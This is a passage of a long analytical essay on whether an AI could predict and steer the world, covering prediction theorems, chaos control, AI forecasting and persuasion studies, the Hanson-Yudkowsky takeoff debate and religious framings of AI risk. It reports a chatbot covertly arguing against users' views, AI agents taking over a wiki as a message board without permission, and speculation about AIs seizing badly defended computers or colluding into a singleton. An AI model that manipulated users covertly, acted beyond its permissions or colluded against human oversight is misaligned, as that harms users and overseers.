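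A similar problem arises with two machines. Suppose the first has to say whether the second will reply yes, and the second has to say whether the first will reply no. The first is right only if their replies match, and the second is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

To make this exact, let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. Wolpert's "inference device" consists of two functions on U. X(u) is how the device is set up in history u, including the question it has to answer. Y(u) is its answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be whatever the device is meant to predict, such as tomorrow's weather. For each possible value γ, define δ_γ(Γ(u)) as 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise. The device infers Γ if, for every γ, there is a setup x such that

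Y(u) = δ_γ(Γ(u)) for every history u in which X(u) = x.

For every question of the form "Will it be γ?", some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer.

Wolpert's first theorem is that for every device there is some Γ it cannot infer. To prove it, let Γ be the device's own answer Y, and let γ be −1. Then δ_γ(Γ(u)) equals −Y(u), so a correct answer would require Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is always 1 or −1.

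Under the second theorem, two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if they can be set up independently, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If both could do so, some setup of the first would guarantee Y₁ = −Y₂, and some setup of the second would guarantee Y₂ = Y₁. A history containing both setups would then have to satisfy both equations, which is impossible.

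These theorems hold under any physical laws and with any amount of computing power, and they cover observation, memory and control as well as prediction. But they only rule out a guarantee of being right about everything, so a device that cannot predict its own answers might still predict every election and earthquake for a century.

Allowing for probabilities weakens the second limit further. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) shows that two independently settable devices can each predict the other almost perfectly if the setups that produce the contradiction rarely occur together. But if each device has two equally likely setups and the choices are statistically independent, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed ¼, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfection. Both could score ½, for instance by answering one question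 perfectly and guessing at the other, and would then be right three times in four.

The theorems' main consequence for people is that someone who hears a prediction about themselves can defy it. A predictor can avoid this by keeping its prediction secret, as Omega does by sealing it in a box. The theorems also do not rule out a machine that can predict people who cannot predict it. Wolpert's second theorem allows one device in a group to infer all the others, as long as they do not infer it.

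It is easier to make a correct public forecast about a large group than about one contrary person. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecast can come true even if voters react to it. Suppose a city announces that p per cent of commuters will drive tomorrow, some of them change their plans in response, and 90 − p/2 per cent end up driving. If the city announced 40 per cent, 70 per cent would drive, but if it announced 60 per cent, the forecast would be correct. Such a figure exists whenever the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. The machine answering questions about its own reply has no such middle value to choose.

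### Steering without a forecast

A common reply to all these limits is that an agent does not need to forecast a system if it can keep correcting the system's course. A cyclist cannot predict the bicycle's wobbles a minute ahead, but stays upright by responding to each one.

Regular correction can keep errors far smaller than those of a single forecast. Suppose again that errors double every two days. If a controller measures the system every two days to within one unit and pushes it back towards its target, the error grows to about two units between corrections and never gets larger. A forecaster who starts with the same one-unit error and takes no further measurements is off by about 1,000 units after 20 days.

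Chaos can even make control easier, because small pushes have large effects. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method that uses this. A chaotic system typically passes close to many regular, repeating motions but never settles into any of them, because the slightest deviation grows. The method waits until the system comes near one of these motions, then holds it there with small, well-timed adjustments. A record of the system's past behaviour is enough to do this, without the equations that govern it.

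A one-line formula shows the principle. The rule

xₙ₊₁ = r × xₙ × (1 − xₙ), with r = 3.9,

produces numbers that jump about chaotically between 0 and 1. If x were exactly 0.7436 (to four places), it would stay there for ever, but any deviation grows by a factor of about 1.9 at every step and changes sign. If x is 0.01 too high, it will be 0.019 too low at the next step. Raising r from 3.9 to 4 for that one step reduces the deviation to less than 0.001. Repeating such adjustments keeps x almost still, although nobody could have predicted its path for long without them. Within the year, experimenters had used the method on a real physical system and could switch it between two repeating motions at will.

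The reply has limits, because the controller has to keep watching and acting. Once it loses contact, the system soon becomes unpredictable again. The method of Ott and colleagues also selects among motions that the system already has. Sending a system to a distant state with a single early push is a different task, because it requires knowing how that push will grow. For example, causing a tornado in Texas by releasing a butterfly in Brazil would require a forecast that chaos rules out.

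People are also harder to steer than a formula because they can resist. A general who suspects the enemy can predict her may choose a route by tossing a coin. Insight into her character then can't reveal the route before the coin lands. An opponent with enough troops could block both roads, but that takes resources as well as intelligence. Steering by feedback also requires repeated attempts, which coups and wars seldom allow.

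### Predicting one person

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave either chaotically or quite regularly. Nobody knows which is more typical of a whole brain, or whether disturbances at the level of atoms ever grow large enough to change a decision. If they do, it would be harder for a machine to control someone precisely for a long time. Even then, most behaviour could remain easy to predict, such as the millions of people taking the same train every morning.

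*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) tested how well a language model could predict individuals' survey answers. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69 per cent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the model was 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. A version given only facts such as age, sex and politics scored 71 per cent on the same measure.

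The 81 per cent figure is a limit on every predictor that works from what people are generally like. If someone's answer depends on mood or a passing thought, even a more intelligent machine cannot predict it from the interview alone.

A model can also have high accuracy while barely distinguishing one person from another. If nine people in ten give the same answer, a model that predicts that answer for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people averaged about 0.2. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same model without the personal information.

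Models predict people's choices better when they can train on large numbers of actual choices. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built Centaur (*Nature*, 2025) by training a language model on more than ten million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In all but one of the experiments they compared, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. The average gain was modest, with Centaur assigning about 14 per cent more probability than those models to the choices people actually made.

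The average behavior of many people is far more predictable than one person's, just as July's average weather is easier to predict than the weather on 9 July. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Robb Willer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how much each treatment in 70 survey experiments, with about 105,000 participants in total, would change people's answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, although it tended to exaggerate their size.

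The course of a life may be harder to predict than either. In a competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about each of some 4,200 families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict outcomes at age fifteen. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, but only about a twentieth in outcomes such as eviction. Those methods are old now, and a modern system would probably find more in the same records. But the records do not include later events that could affect the child, such as a teacher taking an interest or a factory closing.

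### Forecasting world events

Forecasters of politics and economics also do much better over short periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of expert predictions over two decades, found that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. He later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with an unusually good record on questions that resolve within about a year. Researchers usually measure AI forecasting against theirs.

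The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about the future, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. In its first large comparison, in 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096 on 200 questions, members of the public 0.121 and the best model 0.122.

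By October 2025 the best model had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take a year or so. Models have improved greatly since that estimate, so the gap may already have closed.

A machine that matched superforecasters would still be far from the demon. A score of 0.081 is about what a forecaster would get by saying 91 per cent every time and being right 91 per cent of the time. Many of the questions concern prices or statistics a few weeks or months ahead, which are much easier to predict than a revolution. Nobody knows how much lower a score could go, because part of the error comes from ignorance and part from events that no available evidence would have revealed. A machine's one clear advantage is that it can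 revise millions of forecasts every hour as news arrives, which makes it more useful for steering events than for predicting them far ahead.

### Persuasion

AI is already very good at persuasion, the most direct test of steering people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions at changing minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

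This success seems to depend little on predicting individuals. In an earlier study, from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Models were more persuasive when they packed their replies with facts and evidence, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

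Hidden AI persuasion has so far proved much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot on 3,160 people, having it covertly argue against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

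This result counts against the idea that a machine could quietly steer a whole society in any direction. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot argued only when the subject came up, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it. The experiment also covered only one policy, and a chatbot that had learned from millions of attempts might find subtler methods. Even a shift of one point could matter in a close referendum if most voters used the same chatbot.

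Open persuasion is powerful, but it falls far short of control. An average shift of 21 points leaves many people's views unchanged, and those who are persuaded can hear opposing arguments the next day. In Hackenburg's 2025 study, roughly 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month, so anyone using such a system to keep opinions from shifting back would have to keep people talking to it.

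## Whether one system would end up in charge

If an AI has to keep talking to people to maintain their opinions, another AI could change those opinions by arguing the opposite. The oversight claim assumes that no rival is strong enough to interfere in this way. How likely that is depends mostly on how far one project could get ahead of the others, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog in late 2008.

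### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects posts by Hanson and Yudkowsky. They used "foom" to mean a sudden, explosive rise in the ability of a single AI.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

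The closest real case Hanson knew was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

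Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a winner gets ahead. Leads grow when past success makes the next success easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when firms buy from one another, because the winner's suppliers gain too, and when competitors can see what the leader did and copy it. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form of life on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

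Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. With rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, the process that made improvements had stayed the same while its products got better. People invented science but still think with the brains of the first farmers, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part.

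He illustrated this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. The labourer's progress makes a straight line on a graph, but if his speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the line becomes an exponential curve. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to be "flat" below some threshold and "FOOM" above it.

Hanson replied that this theory fitted history poorly, because it implied that the arrival of human culture should have accelerated growth far more than farming or industry did, whereas the three changes looked similar in size. He added that an AI able to rewrite itself might lack the wisdom to do it well. Yudkowsky answered that population and output were the wrong measures. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but burns 10 per cent more energy may only reduce the number of wolves. Yudkowsky's objection is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder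 to test.

Hanson's study of past growth suggested that the world economy might double about every month after the next great innovation. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how many people and firms would share in that growth.

### How a lead widens

Suppose a rival reaches every level of ability exactly three months after the leader, because it either develops at the same rate or copies each of the leader's advances after that delay. The practical value of this lead depends on how much ability grows in three months. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is always about 1.19 times as able as the rival (2^(3/12)). If it doubles every month, the leader is always eight times as able (2³).

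Exponential growth keeps this ratio constant, so the wheelbarrow by itself does not explain how one AI could leave the others behind. For the ratio to widen between two projects on the same path, each doubling has to take less time than the one before. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = gA^(1+s),

where A is ability, g sets the initial speed, and s determines how strongly the growth rate rises with ability. If s is 0, growth is exponential. If s is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The table shows how many times as able the leader is as a rival three months behind, if the leader's first doubling takes a year.

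| Growth in leader's ability so far | s = 0: doublings always take a year | s = 1/6: each takes 11% less time | s = 1: each takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| 8-fold | 1.19 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 64-fold | 1.19 | 1.38 | 9 |
| 1,024-fold | 1.19 | 1.65 | 129 |

The value 1/6 corresponds to Forethought's estimate of how AI software would improve if AI did all the research. The estimate uses r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. With a fixed supply of computing power, s is 1 − 1/r. Forethought's median for r is 1.2, which makes s 1/6, but its range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is below 1, progress slows down. If r is 3.6, the leader in the table would end up about 45 times as able as its rival. Forethought gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

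The initial jump may matter more than r. Forethought expects full automation of AI research to make software progress about eight times faster than in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32. If software had been doubling in ability every year, it would then double about every six weeks. By the time a rival three months behind automated its own research, the leader's software would have doubled twice, making it four times as able. Copying would close the gap only if the delay shrank as quickly as the doubling time.

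### How close the rivals are

No company has had such a lead so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely, and others follow with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a widely used ranking from 1 September in which closed models held the first four places and open ones the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader.

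Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, converted such gaps into time by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

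At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the leading models in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so the lag has not grown steadily. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. But public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for a test they have seen, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data.

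Part of this closeness may come from distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is the kind of information leak Hanson described, and it is hard to stop because customers can use the answers they buy as training material. According to The Decoder, all the major Western AI companies suspect Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, and Anthropic built filters against distillation into Claude Fable 5.

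Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot access. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, while the public got Fable 5 with extra safeguards. Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he uses earlier than public models did. His figures are therefore weak evidence of how far the best secret model is ahead of the best downloadable one, and even weaker evidence of the gaps between the leading companies, since several of them may be withholding models.

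### AI that speeds up AI research

The best current estimate of how much AI accelerates its own development comes from METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced models. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

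Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

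Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which would make the redactions themselves an attempt to stop a leak.

Other measures can easily overstate the effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and people may now produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before, as METR (2026) pointed out in July. Coding is also only part of research. If it made up half the work and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only 1.8 times faster, by the formula used for the shopping trip.

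METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) also found no clear acceleration that year in seven long-running public measures of algorithmic efficiency. These include the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess engine Stockfish, which has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software. Reports of security flaws did accelerate, and those for the encryption library OpenSSL rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. METR suggests that laboratories may be making algorithmic discoveries and keeping them secret. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that it deliberately limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models. Anthropic's customers may therefore get less help with AI research than its own staff do, which would tend to widen the lead.

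In a separate experiment on the same training task, METR (2026) compared the cost of improvements made by people and by AI agents. Each further 1 per cent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending over $10,000 on agents, METR estimated that people became better value once the budget reached somewhere between $0 and $3,000, so the agents provided a few cheap gains at most. The October assessment deserves more weight because these runs were preliminary and stronger models have appeared since.

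Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on that assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as AI roughly doubling the earlier pace. She adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single doubling does not establish that it will compound, because researchers who adopt a powerful tool may speed up once and then stay at the new pace, which would leave s at zero. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

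This evidence supports Yudkowsky on recursion, though AI still works alongside people and does not yet redesign itself alone. It is weaker evidence on whether one company will win, because METR studied only Anthropic. Suppose a rival starts three months behind and keeps working at the old pace while the leader works twice as fast. After a year, the rival will need 15 months to reach the leader's current position. If both have doubled their pace, the rival will still reach each level three months or less after the leader. Mowshowitz writes that METR's finding is consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying, so the speed-up is probably not unique to one company.

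### Chips and experiments

Limited computing power would make it harder for one project to pull far ahead of the others. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that when Forethought asked AI researchers what would hold back a project with plenty of automated researchers, most named the time it takes to run experiments. Even a million copies of a brilliant researcher would have to wait for chips. An AI that could improve its code overnight would still need much longer to build a chip factory. Hanson's point about suppliers also applies, since the existing factories supply the AI's rivals too.

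But the shortage also keeps most people from competing. Only a few companies and governments can pay for the largest data centres, so someone who downloads a model gets its abilities but can't run it on the same scale. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI might also seize badly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. The first AI to do this could gain a lead in computing power without waiting for the factories.

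For now, the field is closer to a handful of well-funded developers a few months apart than to one UberTool. The table shows why that could change quickly. A three-month lead is modest when doublings take a year, but it could become a decisive strategic advantage if they took a week.

### One system, many copies or an alliance

The number of companies is a poor guide to the number of systems, because one company can run millions of copies of a single model. The copies share the same trained parameters, so they tend to have the same goals and blind spots, but each follows its own instructions and has only part of the information. Two copies may work against each other, for instance when one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller.

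Copies can still cooperate, sometimes without anyone's permission. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. If a central controller assigned the work and collected what every copy saw, the copies together could do what the oversight claim requires of one system.

Systems from different developers could also cooperate. In the debate, Yudkowsky listed binding agreements among the things that keep competitors more equal, because competitors who can promise to share the proceeds have less reason to fear losing. AIs that could read one another's code might make such promises more reliably than people can. A strong enough agreement would create a singleton with no single AI in charge. It would protect the AIs that joined it, but people would benefit only if the AIs or their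 controllers wanted to include them.

### Why many systems might not be safer

Hanson's own examples show that power can be widely spread and still leave some people with none. No single tribe of farmers took over the world, but farmers displaced hunters across most of it. People who owned nothing that AIs needed could similarly lose their influence in a competitive economy, even if a thousand AI systems kept one another in check. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher long known for expecting a gradual takeoff, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

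Several systems could also mean several overseers. If five rival governments each used an AI to watch everyone within their borders, each resident would be watched as closely as under a world government. Unlike under Bostrom's singleton, some could escape to a less intrusive country, but only if they could leave and another country would accept them. Rivalry might also increase surveillance, because each government would want to know whether anyone was secretly building a stronger AI.

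Open-weight models make it harder for one company to monopolise AI, but nobody can recall them after release. If such a model turned out to be good at designing weapons, stopping its misuse could require monitoring everyone with enough chips to run it. Bostrom's argument for surveillance would then be stronger than if one careful company had kept the model to itself.

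## Whether a likeness to religion counts against the belief

Geraci, Singler and the critics of TESCREAL have described a likeness between hopes for AI and religious hopes. This likeness is mainly evidence about people, unlike chess matches, weather forecasts and the gaps between AI companies, which are evidence about what machines can do. Critics draw three conclusions from the likeness: that the belief is false because of where it came from, that it is probably false because similar prophecies have failed, and that its holders would keep believing it whatever happened. Any one of these could be right even if the others are wrong.

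### Where the belief came from

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, thought this sounded too much like Genesis and suspected its supporters of religious motives. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint microwave glow from every part of the sky, which Lemaître's theory explained easily and Hoyle's rival theory did not. Hoyle may have been right about some supporters' motives, but the glow was evidence for the theory regardless of them.

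Lists of likenesses to religion can also lead readers to count a likeness as evidence against the belief. First Things' *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, posted the day before a supposed Second Coming, says that both events are expected at a specific moment and that belief in both rests on faith. Neither likeness helps anyone decide whether a machine could design a better machine. The second also relies on a definition of faith from the Letter to the Hebrews, "the evidence of things not seen", which would cover a farmer's belief in next year's harvest. People had long mocked the Singularity as the "rapture of the nerds", and Steven Kaas, who wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, rejected the comparison in an essay called "Rapture of the Nerds, Not".

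A reader with some knowledge of computers can assess the argument for the Singularity without considering its likeness to religion or who first wanted it to be true. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* divides Vinge's version into three steps: people will build computers at least as intelligent as themselves, within perhaps a hundred years; those computers will be able to improve themselves quickly and repeatedly; and this will transform the world beyond recognition. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 51 per cent for the whole argument. At 30 per cent a step, the total is below 3 per cent.

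The origins of a claim do matter when it comes without reasons. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the press hardly asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people building the technology must know best. The complaint is fair, because when someone gives a number without an argument, listeners can judge only the person, including the stories that person grew up with. Once the person explains the number, listeners can judge the explanation instead.

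### A world that nobody protects

Yudkowsky's own account of where his fears came from is almost the reverse of Geraci's. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and lost his belief in God long ago. In October 2008 he published *Beyond the Reach of God*, a thought experiment meant to destroy his remaining optimism.

If someone built a simulated universe to torture conscious beings for ever, a good God who watched everything would stop it. But someone could also ask what a fixed set of rules would produce from a given starting point, without anyone building the simulation. Yudkowsky's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The answer to such a question is mathematical, so even God could not change it. The rules contain nothing about fairness, so if they lead to a Genghis Khan who murders a million people and lives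 happily, that is what happens.

Yudkowsky argues that many atheists still reason as though certain disasters were not allowed, and says he once felt that way about human extinction. By his account, he began to fear extinction when he gave up the last of his trust in providence. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he simply inherited his belief in an apocalypse from religion.

The essay also helps Yudkowsky's critics, because it shows that he still wanted the kind of guardian he had stopped believing in. It ends in the hope that people might make their part of the universe "fair(er)" by building guardrails, so that children could still burn a finger but cars would never run them over. The God who reaches into a computer to stop the torture is doing the job that Yudkowsky had given the Sysop in 2001.

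In "Deep Atheism and AI Risk" (2024), Joe Carlsmith traces the wish for control to the absence of God. A shallow atheist, in his terms, only denies that God exists. A deep atheist also refuses to put nature, parents, tradition or intelligence in God's place. Carlsmith reasons that if no parent is watching over humanity, people have to be vigilant and take charge themselves. His best evidence is what Yudkowsky wrote after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. Their religious family had to suppose that a loving God had allowed it, while Yudkowsky wanted to "remake the pattern of a world that permits this". The explanation fits Yudkowsky well, but Carlsmith offers much less evidence about the thousands of people who share Yudkowsky's worries about AI.

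Intelligence is the most relevant substitute for God here. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, as some philosophers think, one might hope that an intelligent enough machine would discover them and act on them. Yudkowsky regards this hope as another form of misplaced trust. Carlsmith mostly agrees, and adds that a machine could know all about goodness without caring about it, as people sometimes do.

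He is more critical of how Yudkowsky treats disagreement. Being willing to face the worst that the evidence allows doesn't settle how far a particular institution or machine deserves trust. An open-minded person could look carefully and conclude that the danger is small. Constant vigilance takes a lot of time and effort, so the bare possibility of disaster doesn't justify it. Yet Yudkowsky often takes other people's optimism as a sign that they cannot face reality. This is a genetic argument too, like his critics' claim that his fears hide a need for God, and neither argument helps to estimate the danger.

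### Failed apocalypses

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, asked how often similar claims had come true, which avoided the genetic fallacy. He imagined a man who announces that God is coming to earth, maybe in 20 years or maybe in 200. The man says that everyone will die, or worse, if people are unprepared, but that if they are ready they will have heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs thought that most arguments for investing heavily in AI alignment had the same form. All the earlier claims of this kind had been wrong, so he gave the new one a weight very close to zero. He would not let surveys of the community's own experts change his mind, because the members of any group of prophets agree with one another.

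This method, reference-class forecasting, estimates the chance of an event from the record of similar cases. The undergraduate who wrote *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* was 95 per cent sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious stories and that this should lower their credibility to some degree, but did not know by how much. Bayes's theorem shows what the answer depends on:

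odds after noticing the likeness = odds before × P(religious form | true) / P(religious form | false).

Suppose, for illustration, that the religious form appears in 90 per cent of false claims about enormous changes and in 60 per cent of true ones. Someone who gave the AI claim a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would multiply those odds by 60/90 to get 2 to 27, or about 7 per cent. The drop becomes large only if true claims rarely look religious. If only 3 per cent of them did, the estimate would fall from 10 per cent to below 0.4 per cent. Someone whose initial 10 per cent already allowed for the poor record of prophets should not lower it again.

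True warnings can sound very religious, because people use religious language when a danger is big enough. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, compares today's fears with those in England around the year 1000. In 1009, when a Viking army landed in Kent, King Æthelred ordered three days of national prayer and fasting. The Vikings later burned Oxford. By 1014 the king had fled to Normandy, and Archbishop Wulfstan was preaching that the world was "nearing the end". Robbins uses the story to make fun of apocalyptic thinking. The world didn't end, but Wulfstan was right that his country was in serious trouble, and the Danish prince Cnut took the English throne in 1016.

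Several replies to Briggs made a similar point. One commenter imagined a physicist in 1942 warning about atomic weapons, a doctor in January 2020 asking to lock down a province, and an Aztec scout in 1519 reporting strangers in giant boats, whom some priests took for a returning god. An official who ignored the scout because the priests had always been wrong would have made a fatal mistake. Briggs answered that he meant only predictions in which a godlike being brings heaven to the prepared and death to everyone else. Another commenter thought the Aztecs' experience fitted even that description surprisingly well, although examples of the heaven were harder to find.

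These replies pick warnings that came true. A fair count would also include Paul Ehrlich, the American biologist who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. But Briggs's count also has problems, since many failed prophecies are new dates for one Christian story. Under Laplace's rule for someone who starts with no idea how often a kind of event happens, the chance of success next time, after n failures and no successes, is 1/(n + 2). That chance is 0.5 per cent after two hundred independent failures, but 14 per cent if the two hundred amount to only five independent ones.

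Nobody would survive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find that every such prediction failed, whether extinction is rare or common among civilizations. This is a reason to excuse failed predictions of extinction, but not failed predictions of heaven on earth, since people would have been alive to see those come true.

### Choosing the comparison

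The answer also depends on which cases count as similar. Freitas Groff (2023) tried several reference classes in *AI Reference Classes*. One was the arrival of a more capable species, for which his evidence included the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached their territory. He combined the results in a weighted geometric mean, giving less weight to classes that seemed less informative. A single zero would make the mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next most extreme figure.

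An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster from the comparison with failed prophecies and 40 per cent from the comparison with the arrival of new species. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 2 per cent. Putting three-quarters of the weight on the prophecies makes it about 0.4 per cent, and putting three-quarters on the species makes it about 9 per cent, so the forecaster's judgement about which comparison is better changes the answer about twentyfold. *Multitudinous outside views* remarks that if people choose the reference class subjectively, it starts to look like "inside-views all the way down".

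Statisticians can partly solve the reference class problem when they have plenty of data. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* recommends multicalibration, which requires a model's predictions to agree with the record in many overlapping classes at once. An insurer's estimates would have to be right on average for smokers, for forty-year-olds, and for forty-year-old smokers. Insurers can check this because they have records of many smokers' deaths, but there is no comparable record of planets that built a superintelligence.

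A 2009 LessWrong post, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, discusses the cruder rule that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong. The rule is hard to apply because it is hard to decide who belongs to which group. In 2009 it would have counted heavily against people who feared superintelligent AI, since few leading researchers took them seriously. It counts against them much less now that two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning agree with them.

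*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* argues that ordinary base rates can be "pathetically overconservative" about something as unprecedented as advanced AI. That may be true, but prophets have also said that their time was different. The believer therefore has to explain what is different about these machines, and that explanation then matters more than the reference class.

Briggs moved some way towards this view. In a later comment, he still thought claims about a messianic AI were very likely wrong. But he suspected that people raised on Jewish and Christian stories use those stories to express whatever hopes and fears they have about AI, and he warned against treating this as a reason for complacency.

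### What the believers predicted

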